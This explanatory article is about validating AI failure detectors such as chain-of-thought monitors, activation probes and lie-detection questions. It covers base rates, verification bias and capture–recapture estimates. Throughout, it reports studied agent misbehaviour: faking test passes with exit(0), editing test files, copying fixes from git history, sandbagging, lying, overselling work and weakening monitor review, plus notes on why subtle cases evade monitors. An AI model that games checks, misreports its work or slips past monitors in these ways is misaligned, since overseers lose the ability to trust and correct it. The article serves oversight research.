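# Validating AI failure detectors on rare and subtle cases

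## What a failure detector is and how its accuracy is scored

A failure detector is any method that uses evidence about an AI system's behaviour to flag or score failures, such as lying, cheating on a task or breaking a rule. AI companies need detectors because their agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code) produce far more than people can read. Less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), so safety reviewers will almost never see a failure that the detector misses. Validating a detector means estimating how many failures it will miss.

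### The main kinds of detector

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the language-model monitor the most widely adopted approach. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can cheat by inserting `exit(0)`, which ends the run and reports success before the tests have checked anything. A second language model, given the transcript and asked whether the agent misbehaved, can find that line and flag the run. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act (their "chain of thought"), and a monitor that reads it may find the plan to cheat as well as the cheating. Monitoring chains of thought has caught models subverting coding tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that it can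 be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A monitor often answers with a grade. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had their monitor rate its confidence that a model was lying from 0 to 10, and counted 8 or more as a lie.

A probe instead reads a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each word or word fragment. The simplest version is the linear probe, which *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes as a logistic regression at a single layer and position. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states held and where, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and only later turned them into safety monitors. One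 such monitor, from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), flags conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation, and its developers propose it as a first filter before slower and more expensive review.

Some detectors need neither the model's reasoning nor its activations. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) had a model state that the Eiffel Tower is in London, then asked it a fixed list of 48 yes/no questions unrelated to Paris. A few were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" They asked each question separately, resetting the conversation to just after the lie each time, and used a logistic regression to estimate the probability of a lie from the answers. The method works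 because a model that has just lied answers such questions differently from one that has not, though Pacchiardi and colleagues say they do not fully understand why it also works on other models and other kinds of lie. In a finer-grained version, Cooney and colleagues asked 50 questions and recorded the difference between the log-probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", which shows how strongly it favored one answer.

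In a pre-release audit, auditors judge a whole model. They question it, stage situations for it and may use any of the detectors above. An auditor might look for a fault like the one in a model built by Cooney and colleagues, who trained it to believe that its user is a woman and to deny having that belief. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained fault a model organism. When asked directly, the model replied that it had no information about the user's gender, but when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the grammar forces a choice of gender, it used the feminine form.

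### From four counts to a score

A detector can flag or pass a failure, and it can flag or pass a harmless case, so each case it judges has one of four outcomes. The table gives invented counts for one detector. The first two rows cover a test set. The last row covers only the harmless cases when the same detector judges a million real runs that include 100 failures.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
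|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless cases in the test set | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmless runs in deployment | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Sensitivity is the share of failures that the detector flags, here 90%. The miss rate is the share of failures it doesn't flag, here 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so adding cases to the other row doesn't change it.

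Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of harmless cases that the detector correctly passes. A detector with 90% sensitivity that correctly passes 99% of harmless cases scores (0.90 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.945. A detector that flags everything scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy because it gives lies and honest answers equal weight whatever their proportions in the test set. However, the score doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. A detector with 99% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate also scores 0.945, but it raises ten times as many false alarms as the first.

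Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-),$$

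where $S^+$ is the score of a failure and $S^-$ that of a harmless case. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The probe for high-stakes conversations averaged above 0.91 on real-world data unlike the data that its developers had trained it on.

An operator, though, has to pick a threshold, usually a strict one, because false alarms take up reviewers' time. Gao tested a probe on an agent that had just read a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output, to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The AUROC was 0.922, but with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. (Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance and so labels the number of cases insufficient.) A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at a strict threshold. Suppose every failure scores above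 92% of harmless cases and below the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of harmless cases is higher than every failure's score.

For this reason, many evaluations now report sensitivity at a fixed false alarm rate, often 1% or 5%. In two of Gao's other experiments, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64.2% and 71.9% of positive cases, respectively, at a 5% false alarm rate. This measure is reliable only if the threshold is set correctly. Cooney and colleagues re-examined an earlier deception probe whose developers had reported at least 96% sensitivity at a 1% false alarm rate. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, sensitivity was 73.2%.

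A false alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per check or per task. A detector that checks an agent at ten points in a task, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, will wrongly flag $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of harmless tasks if the errors are independent. Gao argues that reviewers' workload depends on how many tasks are flagged, whereas false alarm rates on test sets are often calculated per row.

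### Why most flags can be false

Half the cases in the test set above are failures, as in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which pairs 1,505 failures with 1,505 harmless answers to the same requests. Pairing makes the comparison clean, but most deployments have a very different proportion of failures. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real failures. In the example's million runs, it is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

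The detector itself has not changed. It still catches 90 of the 100 failures and still flags 1% of harmless runs, but 1% of 999,900 is 9,999. Of its 10,089 flags, 90 are real, which is under 1%. In the test set 90 flags out of 91 were real. With sensitivity $s$, false alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$, the share of flags that are real (the precision) is

$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}.$$

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half the flags to be real failures at this base rate. This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy, since a detector that never flags anything would be right in 99.99% of runs.

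The effect is strong even for failures that are fairly common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives an example with 100 user requests, 8 of them malicious. That rate comes from studies of real chatbot traffic and is used as the nearest available proxy for the rate of model misbehaviour. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate flags about 7 of the 8 malicious requests and about 9 of the other 92, so only 44% of its flags are right. Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (Newman and Kohn, 2020) warns that a study that samples sick and healthy people separately provides no information about how likely a patient who tests positive is to be ill.

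*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites one developer whose monitoring flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. About 50 of those reach human review. Later filters have to discard the other 99.95% of flagged transcripts, and they may discard real failures along with false alarms. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, objects that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts it constructs to contain harmful actions) but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 90% of failures and a later filter keeps 80% of those, the sensitivity of the whole pipeline is 72%.

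### Rare, subtle and early

A failure can be hard to catch because it has a low base rate, meaning that it rarely happens. This is easy to confuse with the failure being subtle, meaning that it leaves only faint evidence, or early, meaning that little has happened by the time the detector has to judge. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate rarity from subtlety when they discuss a chatbot that has learned to tell convincing falsehoods. Its lies may be subtle, so human evaluators miss some, and infrequent, so researchers struggle to collect many.

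Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database once in a million runs and reports the deletion in its closing message. That failure is rare but obvious to anyone who reads the log. If a chatbot abandons a correct answer for the user's mistaken one in a tenth of its conversations, the failure is common but subtle. The wrong answer in each transcript could be an ordinary error, and a monitor that sees only that transcript can't compare it with what the model would have answered without the user's influence. Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison by running the same model with and without a misleading cue. They kept only the cases in which it answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it.

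How subtle a failure is can depend on what the detector reads. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying, and the other was honest because it did not have the goal. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure and a reader could not tell from them which model was lying, but a probe on the activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

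Early cases are often subtle because the plainest evidence tends to come last. *PreAct-Bench* consists of such cases. In one, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, revises the weights in a scoring rubric and discusses which applicants suit which faculty. Each step looks proper, but together they prepare a covert selection of favoured candidates. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict where the run is heading. Early cases can also be obvious, as when an agent writes in its first line of reasoning that it intends to fake the tests.

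Studies also differ on the point from which they measure how early an alarm is. *PreAct-Bench* counts back from the first overtly unethical action. Hollinsworth and colleagues mark a failure's onset at the first step that a judge model labels as part of the agent's hidden task. They treat every earlier step as harmless, so an alarm there counts as false. A quiet preparatory step could therefore come before the failure under *PreAct-Bench*'s definition but after its onset under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition.

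Rarity does not change a detector's sensitivity, but it lowers the share of flags that are real and leaves testers with few examples. Subtlety can lower sensitivity, and so can earliness, because some of the evidence is not available yet. A published sensitivity is therefore specific to the failures in its test set. Newman and Kohn make the same point about disease, where sensitivity depends on how severe the cases in the study are. Applying a figure from one mix of cases to another produces an error known as spectrum bias.

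Before deployment, testers often have no real examples of the failures they want to detect. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) sets out to estimate the probability that a monitor will fail to flag the transcript containing an agent's first dangerous action, which has not yet happened. Testers have to create artificial examples instead, and the measured miss rate depends on how they create them. Reports from real use can suffer from verification bias, which occurs when a case's chance of being checked depends on whether the detector flagged it.

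According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, OpenAI ran a monitor on its own coding agents for five months, over tens of millions of runs. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, and the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. GovAI objects that this match "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases". In that case, a monitor could match every report whether it catches all subtle failures or none. It is therefore unclear how well a score on obvious cases predicts performance on rare, subtle or early ones.

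## How test sets fill up with obvious failures

Testers usually fill test sets with obvious failures unintentionally. They need many failures, which real use rarely supplies, and they need to be sure that each one is actually a failure. So they instruct models to misbehave, search old transcripts for suspicious words, review what a detector has flagged, and discard doubtful labels. Each of these steps makes an obvious failure more likely than a subtle one to reach the final set.

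### Producing and finding failures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built a set of 10,919 agent transcripts to test its own monitors. METR's *MALT* (2025) reports that 1,676 of them contain a behaviour the monitors should catch, such as reward hacking (scoring well by getting around a task's rules) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). METR produced about 90% of those 1,676 by instructing a model to misbehave.

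The model had instructions not to get caught in its code or its output, but it often set out the whole plan in its reasoning. In one run it listed the steps it would take to pass for a weaker model, including "Make some reasoning errors". It also often mentioned that the user had told it to sabotage the task. Those remarks would have revealed the exercise, so METR had a second model edit them out. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The intent to sabotage was still explicit in the edited reasoning. METR warns that the prompted examples "are often obvious" and that agents may be capable of subtler strategies. Its best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.91 on sandbagging, and access to the reasoning was key to that performance. That access may help much less when a model doesn't write its plan down.

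Producing failures by instruction also favours models that follow instructions. METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every sandbagging run, partly because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models complied far less often. The sandbagging examples in the collection therefore show only how Claude 3.7 Sonnet sandbags.

The misbehaviour in the other 171 runs was unprompted. METR found the reward hacking among them by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having a model classify transcripts. People then reviewed every case. Such a search will catch an agent that describes its own trick as a hack, but will probably miss one that gains a few plausible points and describes its work in neutral terms. METR also looked for unprompted sandbagging and found none, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because an agent that holds back slightly gets an ordinary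 score, and METR thinks that some sandbagging can't be detected from transcripts at all.

### Reviewing only what detectors flag

Existing detectors often pick the cases that people review. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, used this procedure to measure how often coding agents cheat. They tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI on 154 hard programming problems. For each one, they gave the agent a folder containing the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases with their answers, and the script that runs the tests. The agent could read the answers and edit the script, so cheating was easy. They also held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent.

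They looked for cheating in three ways. One check flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and another flagged any change to the test files. Five language models also each read the problem and the agent's final solution and judged whether the agent had cheated. If any of these raised a flag, a person made the final decision. People reviewed 27 problems, and the confirmed cases included 12 of reward hacking among the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On problems with sound test cases, GPT-5 as a judge had one false alarm and no known misses.

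A cheat that one judge missed would normally become known only if another detector flagged the same solution. The hidden tests can reveal a solution that merely stores the visible answers, but Gabor and colleagues found two situations in which they didn't help. Claude sometimes stored only a few of the answers and failed even the visible tests, so the hidden-test check didn't apply. In three other cases, it wrote a shortcut that passed the hidden tests too, because the test cases covered the problem poorly. They class such shortcuts as misaligned behaviour, a milder category than reward hacking. In both situations, only the language-model judges remained, and because they all used the same prompt, a solution that misled one could easily have misled the others.

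Gabor and colleagues call their measured prevalence a lower bound for this reason. They spot-checked some unflagged solutions and consider it unlikely that many illegitimate ones passed every test and also evaded the judge. This is plausible for contest problems, where the whole solution fits in one short file. It is less reassuring for solutions that fail a test, and they expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger codebases. Missed cases would not invalidate the lower bound, but they would make a sensitivity calculated from the same reviews too high. A test of a new detector on the 12 confirmed cases would also contain only cheating that existing detectors can already find.

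### Labels, categories and publication

Testers want labels that nobody disputes, so they may keep a case only when two annotators agree on its label. Suppose that each annotator, working independently, recognises 95% of obvious failures and 50% of subtle ones. Both will recognise 90% of the obvious failures but only 25% of the subtle ones. If the pool held equal numbers of each, 78% of the failures they both recognised would be obvious. The annotators would disagree about half of the subtle failures, which would be dropped. Both would miss the remaining quarter, which would enter the test set labelled as harmless. A detector that correctly flagged one of these would be marked as raising a false alarm.

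*EvilGenie* gives a small example of how discarding disputed cases changes a score. In nine of its problems, the test cases were wrong or rejected valid answers, and it was often debatable whether an agent had cheated. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 confirmed cases, a miss rate of 16.7%, and both were from these nine problems. Excluding them would lower its miss rate to zero. The exclusion is reasonable because the labels may be wrong, but it also removes the hard cases.

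A similar effect occurs in studies of medical tests. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains that excluding patients with ambiguous test results raises measured sensitivity, because the test was especially likely to miss the sick patients among them. *Recognising Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests Part 1* (Hall, Kea and Wang, 2019) lists dropping indeterminate results as a frequent source of spectrum bias. In these studies the test being evaluated gives the ambiguous result, whereas annotators disagree about the true label. The comparison therefore holds only to the extent that the transcripts that confuse annotators also confuse detectors.

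Testers also have to decide which kinds of failure to look for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used 8,600 real coding sessions, so it didn't depend on prompted misbehaviour. It counted two behaviours, chosen after reading individual sessions: overselling, in which the agent presents its work as more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens review of its work without permission. A language-model judge with a detailed rubric found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. These figures don't include other kinds of misbehaviour.

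Even within the two categories, the researchers mostly checked cases that the judge had already flagged. They particularly wanted to avoid false positives among severe cases. They revised each rubric after rereading flagged cases, and a second model then argued against every severe flag and could overturn it. No model argued that a session the judge had passed was really a failure, although the researchers did compare the judge's results with a small hand-labelled set. The two percentages are therefore better protected against overcounting than against missed failures.

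Selection can continue when researchers write up their results. In a follow-up to its work on agentic misalignment, Anthropic simulated deployments in which a failure could do harm, reviewed the transcripts by hand and wrote case studies of those that gave "compelling evidence" of harmful or misaligned behaviour. This is a sensible way to show that a problem exists, but a team that built a test set from published cases would miss the transcripts with only suggestive evidence.

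### Harmless examples can be too easy

If the harmless cases in a test set are unrealistically easy, the measured false alarm rate will be too low. In medicine this happens when researchers compare sick patients with people in excellent health, whom Hall and colleagues call the "wellest of the well". *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* traces the problem to recruiting the two groups separately, which tends to bring in people whose condition is more clear-cut than in practice. Kohn and colleagues recommend asking whether the healthy group includes people whom a doctor might realistically suspect of having the disease. One study of spinal abscess used such a group, comparing abscess patients with emergency patients who had spine pain but no abscess.

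For a cheating detector, the equivalent is an honest run that looks like cheating. *EvilGenie* reports several. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script, which looks like sabotage, but it did this after its correct solution had passed, apparently because it had been trained to tidy up. In another case, Claude computed the right answers and then adjusted the number of decimal places for particular test cases because the tests required an exact format. GPT-5 called this reward hacking, but the human reviewers did not. If the harmless half of a test set consists of routine successes, the detector is never tested on cases like these.

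Harmless cases can also be easy to identify for reasons unrelated to behaviour. METR passed the reasoning from every run, including the harmless ones, through the same editor. If it had edited the reasoning only in its prompted runs, a detector might have learned to recognise the editing.

### Verification bias and its correction

Reviewing mainly what a detector has flagged leads to verification bias, a familiar problem in medicine, where definitive tests are often invasive. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a scan for cancer that has spread. Doctors can biopsy a bright spot on the scan, but when the scan is clear, they don't know where to biopsy. Kohn and colleagues cite an extreme case, a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen had an apparent sensitivity of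 96% for appendicitis, but 95% of the children without appendicitis also had it. Surgeons rarely operate on children who lack this pain, so most children without it never entered the study, whether or not they had appendicitis.

The same thing happens with a failure detector. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 runs, 100 are obvious failures, 100 are subtle failures and 9,800 are harmless. The detector flags 90 of the obvious failures, 20 of the subtle ones and 98 of the harmless runs. Reviewers check every flagged run and a random 2% of the rest, and they judge each run correctly. The table gives the average result.

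| | Flagged, all checked | Passed | Passed and checked | Passed and checked, times 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 110 | 90 | 1.8 | 90 |
| Harmless runs | 98 | 9,702 | 194 | 9,702 |

If the reviewers count each failure they found once, the detector appears to have caught 110 out of 111.8, a sensitivity of 98%. But they checked only one in 50 of the passed runs, so each failure they found there represents 50. With that weight, the 1.8 failures found in passed runs become 90, and the sensitivity is 110 / 200, or 55%. Unweighted counts also make the false alarm rate look worse than it is. The detector flagged 98 of the 292 harmless runs that reviewers read, which suggests a false alarm rate of 34%, but the weighted rate is 1%.

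Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. Let $n_1$ be the number of flagged runs and $n_0$ the number of passed runs. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of failures that reviewers find among the runs they check in each group. The corrected sensitivity is

$$\frac{n_1 p_1}{n_1 p_1 + n_0 p_0}.$$

The share $p_1$ is the detector's precision. As de Groot and colleagues note, it needs no correction when the test result alone determines which cases get checked. Reviewing only the flagged cases can therefore give a sound estimate of precision, but it gives no estimate of $p_0$, which is needed to calculate sensitivity.

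The correction can be very large. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, applied it to data from a light-based test for breast cancer. Of 900 women who took the test, only 88 had a biopsy. Sensitivity was 78.8% among those 88 and 29.2% after the Begg and Greenes correction (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 44.9%). In a study of liver scans, where doctors had verified 344 of 650 patients, the correction lowered sensitivity only from 89.5% to 83.6%.

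The method works only if, among runs with the same detector result, those that reviewers check are as likely to be failures as those they don't. Checking a random sample of the passed runs meets this condition, but checking the runs that users complain about does not, because people complain about problems they have noticed. De Groot and colleagues point out that testers can't confirm the condition from their data, because the information they would need is missing. In *EvilGenie*, the combined results of several detectors determined which solutions people reviewed. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction for that situation, using three screening tests. Applying it would still require people to review a random sample of the solutions that no detector had flagged.

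Two problems remain even with a random sample. Reviewers can only find a whole number of failures, and in the example, finding one instead of two would raise the estimate from 52% to 69%. They also have to recognise subtle failures without a flag pointing to them. If they recognised only a quarter of the 80 subtle failures among the passed runs, the weighted sensitivity would average 79%, when the true figure is 55%.

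Sometimes testers label every case but use a weaker method for the ones the detector passed. de Groot and colleagues give the example of a quick test for elbow fractures. Patients who couldn't straighten the arm were to have an X-ray, while most of those who could got only a follow-up phone call. Some of the second group had X-rays anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to recalculate the results, the share of patients without a fracture among those who could straighten the arm fell below the 97% the test was supposed to reach.

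METR's checking was also uneven. People reviewed all 1,676 runs with a labelled behaviour, but nobody has thoroughly checked 8,229 of the runs that METR presumes harmless. METR expects about 6% of those harmless labels to be wrong, or roughly 490 runs, nearly three times the 171 unprompted cases it found and labelled. METR reports its monitors' accuracy only on the runs people reviewed, which keeps these errors out of its scores.

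### Estimating missed failures from the overlap of two detectors

Random checks take a lot of reading when failures are rare. If one passed run in 10,000 is a failure, reviewers have to read about 10,000 of them to find one. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, takes less work. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

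Two detectors can take the place of the two catches. Say the first finds $n_1$ real failures, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same. The estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

This estimate is accurate if the detectors work independently and every failure is equally easy to catch. The second condition fails when a set mixes obvious and subtle failures. Suppose a set has 50 obvious failures, of which each detector catches 95%, and 100 subtle ones, of which each catches 20%. Each detector finds 67.5 failures on average, and about 49.1 of these are found by both (45.1 obvious and 4 subtle). The estimated total is $67.5^2 / 49.1$, or about 93 failures, but the set contains 150. Together the detectors found about 86, so the estimate implies that they missed about 7, when they actually missed about 64.

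The estimate is too low because the shared cases are nearly all obvious ones. Judged by the overlap, each detector seems to catch 73% of failures, while the true figure is 45%. If $p$ is the chance that either detector catches a given failure, then approximately

$$\frac{\hat{N}}{N} = \frac{(\text{mean of } p)^2}{\text{mean of } p^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 when all failures are equally easy to catch and falls as they vary more in how easy they are to catch. In the example it is $0.45^2 / 0.3275$, or 0.62.

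Applying the formula separately to the obvious and subtle failures would give 50 and 100, the correct totals. That requires sorting the failures by subtlety, and the subtle total would depend on an overlap of about four cases. Using detectors that examine different evidence, such as a transcript monitor and an activation probe, makes it less likely that both will miss the same failures. But if each mainly catches its own kind of failure, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. A failure that neither detector could catch does not affect any of the counts. With two similar monitors, the estimate is best treated as a lower bound.

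### Looking for unusual behaviour without categories

Capture–recapture estimates how many failures were missed but doesn't locate them, and its detectors look only for what their designers had in mind. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) illustrates the second limit with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair known software bugs. Some agents had run `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, and found the official repair there. When Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the command "a routine investigation step", but it recognised the problem once they had described the exploit.

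Hodoscope, their tool, doesn't classify behaviour as good or bad. It compares groups of runs, such as different models on one benchmark, and directs a human reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one group. It first splits each run into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, giving what the agent did and why, without project-specific names. A second model turns the summary into a list of numbers, and a standard projection method places similar summaries near each other on a flat map. For each group $g$ out of $K$, the tool then estimates how densely that group's actions fill each point $x$ of the map, written $\hat{f}_g(x)$, and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

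$$\Delta_g(x) = \hat{f}_g(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat{f}_{g'}(x).$$

Regions where the difference is positive appear in red, and the reviewer clicks on points there to read the actions. The tool can also rank a group's actions for review, favouring those in distinctive regions and far from the ones already chosen.

Hodoscope's strongest result came from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been deleted from a software library. Hodoscope showed a cluster of `git` commands distinctive of one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark's builders had left the project's history in place, and the model was copying the original code from it. With the history removed, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Nobody had reported this flaw before. Zhong and colleagues also rediscovered the SWE-bench exploit and several kinds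 of cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Two of Hodoscope's three authors had helped create ImpossibleBench, so rediscovering the cheating there is weaker evidence than finding the new flaw.

To measure the saving in effort, they counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour.

| Benchmark | Share of actions that count as misbehaviour | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
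|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

The comparison between groups mattered most on ImpossibleBench. Without it, the reviewer would have read 62 actions on average instead of 4. Using weaker summarising and embedding models made little difference.

These figures measure the search for obvious misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues needed a fixed rule for what counted as cheating, so on ImpossibleBench they counted only edits to test files and left out forms that were harder to judge. This rule may overstate how long the reviewer would take to find a first cheat, since an uncounted one could come up earlier. The scores also don't show how well the tool finds subtle cases. The summaries could hide some of these cases, because the summarising model is told to leave out the content of code output and describe actions in generic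 terms. A slightly dishonest edit and an honest one could therefore get nearly the same description.

Hodoscope also needs a suitable comparison group, and it loses much of its advantage if every group misbehaves equally often. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster. The tool is therefore better suited to unfamiliar failures that recur than to truly rare ones. Because it only proposes cases for people to examine, it does not estimate how many failures remain.

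Once people have found a new kind of failure, they can describe it to an ordinary monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope to a monitor's prompt and tested it on ImpossibleBench. This raised the AUROC of GPT-4o-mini, a weak monitor, from 0.619 to 0.684. But it lowered the sensitivity of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, from 86% to 58% at a 5% false alarm rate. The stronger monitor may have focused on cheating that resembled the examples, even though the prompt said they were not exhaustive.

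## How the mix of cases changes measured accuracy

A test set that consists mostly of obvious failures inflates a detector's measured sensitivity, even when every label is correct. Medical researchers met the same problem with diagnostic tests. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein reviewed a series of studies to find out why many tests had proved worthless after a promising start. They found that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, and had not always kept the reading of the test independent of the final diagnosis.

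In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe the history of a test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance that some tumours release into the blood. In an early study, 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum had raised levels, while healthy people had much lower ones. The test was far less accurate when researchers tried it on patients with earlier-stage cancers and on people with other cancers or bowel disorders, and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening. Jaeschke and colleagues point out that almost any test can tell healthy people from severely ill ones, so success at that task is little evidence that a test is useful.

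Recruiting severely ill and healthy people separately is the study design most exposed to this problem, and many test sets for failure detectors resemble it. Rutjes (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, allows that such a design can be useful early when investigating a new test. For example, a monitor that misses blatant cheating can be rejected without further testing. For an overall evaluation, Rutjes says the sample should resemble the patients whom doctors would test in practice.

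### Overall sensitivity is a weighted average

Suppose testers sort failures into levels of subtlety. Let $w_k$ be the share of failures at level $k$, and let $s_k$ be the chance that the detector flags a failure at that level. A randomly chosen failure is at level $k$ with probability $w_k$, and the detector then flags it with probability $s_k$. Adding these products over all levels gives the overall sensitivity:

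$$s = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The detector and its threshold determine each $s_k$, but the testers determine each $w_k$ when they assemble the test set. If a tenth of the failures are subtle, a detector that catches 95% of obvious failures and 40% of subtle ones has a sensitivity of $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40$, or 89.5%. If seven tenths are subtle, its sensitivity is 56.5%.

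Published sensitivities can therefore rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a second detector catches 97% of obvious failures and 55% of subtle ones, beating the first on both. If its developers test it on a set in which 70% of the failures are subtle, they will report a sensitivity of 67.6%, which looks much worse than the 89.5% the first team got on its easier set.

The false alarm rate is also a weighted average, over the different kinds of harmless case. Correcting for the base rate does not fix errors in the sensitivity or the false alarm rate. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) shows this with an invented test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds 97% sensitivity and a 3% false alarm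 rate. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, these figures imply that 78% of positive results are right. A second study, in the general population, finds 72% sensitivity and an 8% false alarm rate, which implies that only 50% are right. Both calculations use the same base rate, but the first is wrong because its sensitivity and false alarm rate come from clear-cut cases.

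The base rate does not appear in the formula for sensitivity, but in practice the two often change together. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) uses data from 1,781 women who had a cervical smear and a more thorough examination. Among women attending routine screening, 5% had the disease and the smear caught 70% of those cases. In clinics that saw women with earlier abnormal smears, 62% had the disease and the smear caught 93% of cases. Part of the gap arose because the people reading the smears normally knew each woman's history. When pathologists reread the slides without that information and settled their disagreements, the smear caught 75% of cases in the screening group and 89% in the clinic group. A failure detector may face a similar shift when it moves from staged tests, which provoke blatant misbehaviour, to routine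 use.

### Why AUROC hides the loss

Let the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the scores of failures follow one with mean $d$ and the same spread. Subtler failures have a smaller $d$. The difference between a random failure's score and a random harmless case's score is then normal with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

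$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 2.33, so the sensitivity there is $\Phi(d - 2.33)$.

If obvious failures have a separation of 3 and subtle ones a separation of 1, different mixes give the following results.

| Share of failures that are subtle | AUROC | Sensitivity at a 1% false alarm rate |
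|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.96 | 68% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 29% |
| All | 0.76 | 9% |

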